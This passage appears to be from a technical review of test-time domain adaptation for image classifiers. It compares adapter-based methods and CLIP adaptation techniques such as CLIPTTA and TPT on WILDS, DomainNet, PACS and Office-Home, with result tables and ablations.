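Here $r=16$ is the number of columns in each thin matrix, and $\alpha=32$ scales the change. The adapted encoder then classifies all images from that domain. A second version averages the codes first, then computes a single change, $M(\bar c)$.

Each training round uses 16 support images and a separate set of 16 labeled images from one source domain. The classification loss on the labeled images updates only the networks that produce the weight changes.

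The next table compares both versions with earlier methods, all on ViT-B/16. LoRA fine-tuning learns one fixed set of added weights for all domains. DA-MergeLoRA learns several such sets from the source domains and mixes them based on the support images. In PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, the task is to estimate wealth from satellite images. The score is the correlation between estimated and true wealth in the group where the model does worst.

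| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | iWildCam, accuracy | FMoW, worst region | FMoW, average | PovertyMap, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no adaptation | 35.21 | 75.30 | 39.42 | 57.25 | 0.517 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, no adaptation | 31.83 | 73.24 | 39.50 | 53.67 | 0.518 |
| L2C | 35.2 | 73.4 | 40.9 | 54.8 | 0.50 |
| DA-MergeLoRA | 33.62 | 73.70 | 52.26 | 57.60 | 0.56 |
| Proposal2Adapter, averaging changes | 37.82 | 74.91 | 43.94 | 57.45 | 0.580 |
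| Proposal2Adapter, averaging codes | 39.22 | 75.36 | 46.48 | 58.95 | 0.562 |

On iWildCam, the better version gains 4.0 points of macro F1 over full fine-tuning, with standard deviations of about one point over five runs. Accuracy hardly changes, so the gain probably comes mostly from less common species. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the learning rates of both baselines were tuned on the validation cameras. But MABN had already reached 38.3 in 2023 with a ResNet-50, so three years of newer methods and a stronger pretrained model have added little at this size.

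On FMoW, the gains are largest in the worst region, which matters most for the benchmark. Averaging codes improves on full fine-tuning by 7.1 points in the worst region and 1.7 on average. DA-MergeLoRA gains 12.8 points in the worst region but only 0.4 on average. All five regions also appear in the training data, so these methods may learn which weights suit each region and then recognize the region from the support images, which is easier than adapting to a new part of the world.

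### What the support images contribute

To check that the support images matter, the paper also tested the model with images from the wrong camera. For the version that averages changes, macro F1 was 21.8 points higher with the correct camera's images. Most of that gap reflects the harm done by a wrong adapter rather than the benefit of adaptation, because the model scored only about 16 to 18 with the wrong images, far below the 35.2 of ordinary fine-tuning. The adapter may partly encode which animals live at a site. A camera that is moved therefore needs a new adapter.

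With only four images, both versions kept about 97% of their 16-image score. With a single image, they scored 34.0 and 32.9, slightly below full fine-tuning without adaptation.

The number of training cameras matters much more. With only 53 source cameras instead of 212, both versions scored about 26. The paper also added 1,264 cameras whose labels WILDS normally withholds, and used the same images for ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the resulting macro F1.

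| Method | ViT-B/16, 212 cameras | ViT-B/16, 1,476 cameras | ViT-L/14, 212 cameras | ViT-L/14, 1,476 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 35.2 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| Proposal2Adapter, averaging changes | 37.8 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 49.3 |
| Proposal2Adapter, averaging codes | 39.2 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

Switching from a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 to the larger model adds 5.9 points. Training the ViT-B/16 on the extra labeled cameras instead adds 5.2, and adapting it adds 4.0. With both the larger model and all the cameras, adaptation's lead shrinks to 0.7 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The amount of training also differed between methods, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

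### Is CLIP better without fine-tuning?

CLIP can classify images without training on the dataset at all. It compares an image's feature vector $z$ with the text features $t_c$ of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c=\frac{\exp(z\cdot t_c/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(z\cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how confident the predictions are. This works badly on most WILDS datasets, as the scores above show, but very well on pictures of everyday objects. The DomainNet accuracies from Chi and colleagues are for ViT-B/16. The fine-tuned model and L2C trained on five styles and faced the sixth.

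| Test domain | CLIP, unadapted | CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | L2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 69.9 | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| Infographics | 48.2 | 22.5 | 52.1 |
| Paintings | 65.4 | 46.5 | 69.4 |
| Quick drawings | 14.5 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| Photographs | 82.3 | 58.7 | 85.5 |
| Sketches | 62.5 | 52.5 | 67.1 |
| Average | 57.1 | 44.4 | 61.2 |

Fine-tuning, which was essential on iWildCam and FMoW, lowers CLIP's score by almost 13 points here. It probably overwrites general knowledge of visual styles that five training styles can't replace. Gentler settings might do less damage, but even MIRO, a training method that keeps the features close to the pretrained ones, reached only 54.0%. Comparing L2C only with fine-tuned CLIP would therefore show a gain of 17 points, although its gain over unadapted CLIP is 4.1.

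Pretraining makes a larger difference than any of these methods. MABN, on a smaller network without CLIP's pretraining, averaged 45.5% on DomainNet. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on DomainNet reached 48.3%, nine points below a CLIP model that had no DomainNet training, so the architecture doesn't explain CLIP's lead. CLIP may well have already trained on many web images in DomainNet's styles, such as clipart, paintings and infographics.

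Results on DomainNet-126 are similar. *COLA* reports an average of 87.0% and gains over unadapted CLIP of 2.2 points with ViT-B/16 and 3.4 points with ResNet-101. Unadapted CLIP with ViT-B/16 was already slightly better than the best earlier adaptation method.

### Adapting CLIP on PACS and Office-Home

*CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim et al., 2025) adapted CLIP without training on source domains, so any gain comes from the test images. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/16 in percent and the changes in percentage points. ETA is a version of Tent that skips unhelpful images. TPT learns a text prompt for each image that makes the average prediction over altered copies of the image more confident.

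| Method | PACS | Office-Home | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 96.1 | 82.5 | 25.5 |
| Tent | +0.5 | +0.9 | −7.9 |
| ETA | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| SAR | +0.1 | +1.3 | +8.1 |
| RoTTA | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| TPT | −2.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| TDA | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| CLIPTTA | +1.4 | +1.7 | +15.6 |

Unadapted CLIP is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50s trained on three styles, by about ten points on PACS and over 15 on Office-Home. The best adaptation method adds less than two points to CLIP's accuracy on either dataset, which removes about a third of its errors on PACS and a tenth on Office-Home. The difference between natural styles and artificial corruption is as large as it was for older networks.

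CLIPTTA, the method of Lafon and colleagues, replaces Tent's loss with one closer to CLIP's own training. Each of the $N$ images in a batch receives the caption $\hat t_j$ of its predicted class. The main loss is the entropy of each image's match with these $N$ captions:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\hat t_j/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(z_i\cdot\hat t_l/\tau)},\qquad L=-\sum_{i,j}q_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

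If the model predicts the same class for every image, all captions are identical and every $q_{ij}$ equals $1/N$. Small changes to the image features then no longer affect this loss term, so it stops updating the model. Tent has no such safeguard. CLIPTTA also adds a memory of confident images and a term that favors balanced predictions. In an ablation on other datasets, most of the gain came from the new loss, but there is no such ablation for PACS or Office-Home.

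Labeling a few target images may help more than any of these approaches. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning an ordinary source model on 65 labeled target images, one per class, beat Tent on Office-Home.

### What drives the gains on CLIP?

The 2026 study by Huang and colleagues varied the parts of CLIP adaptation separately. It covers four variants of ImageNet with natural shifts, including sketches and artistic renditions, but not PACS, Office-Home or DomainNet. Methods that adapt the normalization layers, including Tent and SAR, gained only 0.3 to 0.7 points on the ImageNet variants.

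Methods that work on one image at a time get much of their benefit from using many altered copies of the image. With one update step, using more copies added 3.8 points to TPT and 7.5 to TPS, which shifts the text features of each class. Increasing the steps from one to 20 added about four points to TPT, but took 15 times the computing time. It added less than one point to TPS.

ZERO takes a vote among the model's most confident predictions on augmented copies of an image, without updating the model. It averaged 60.9% accuracy on the four datasets, compared with 59.9% for TPT and 57.2% for unadapted CLIP. This too shows that part of the gain papers attribute to adaptation comes from combining several predictions. Updates can still help, since TPS reached 63.0%.

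Carrying such updates from one image to the next brought back the risk of collapse. TPT normally resets after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.
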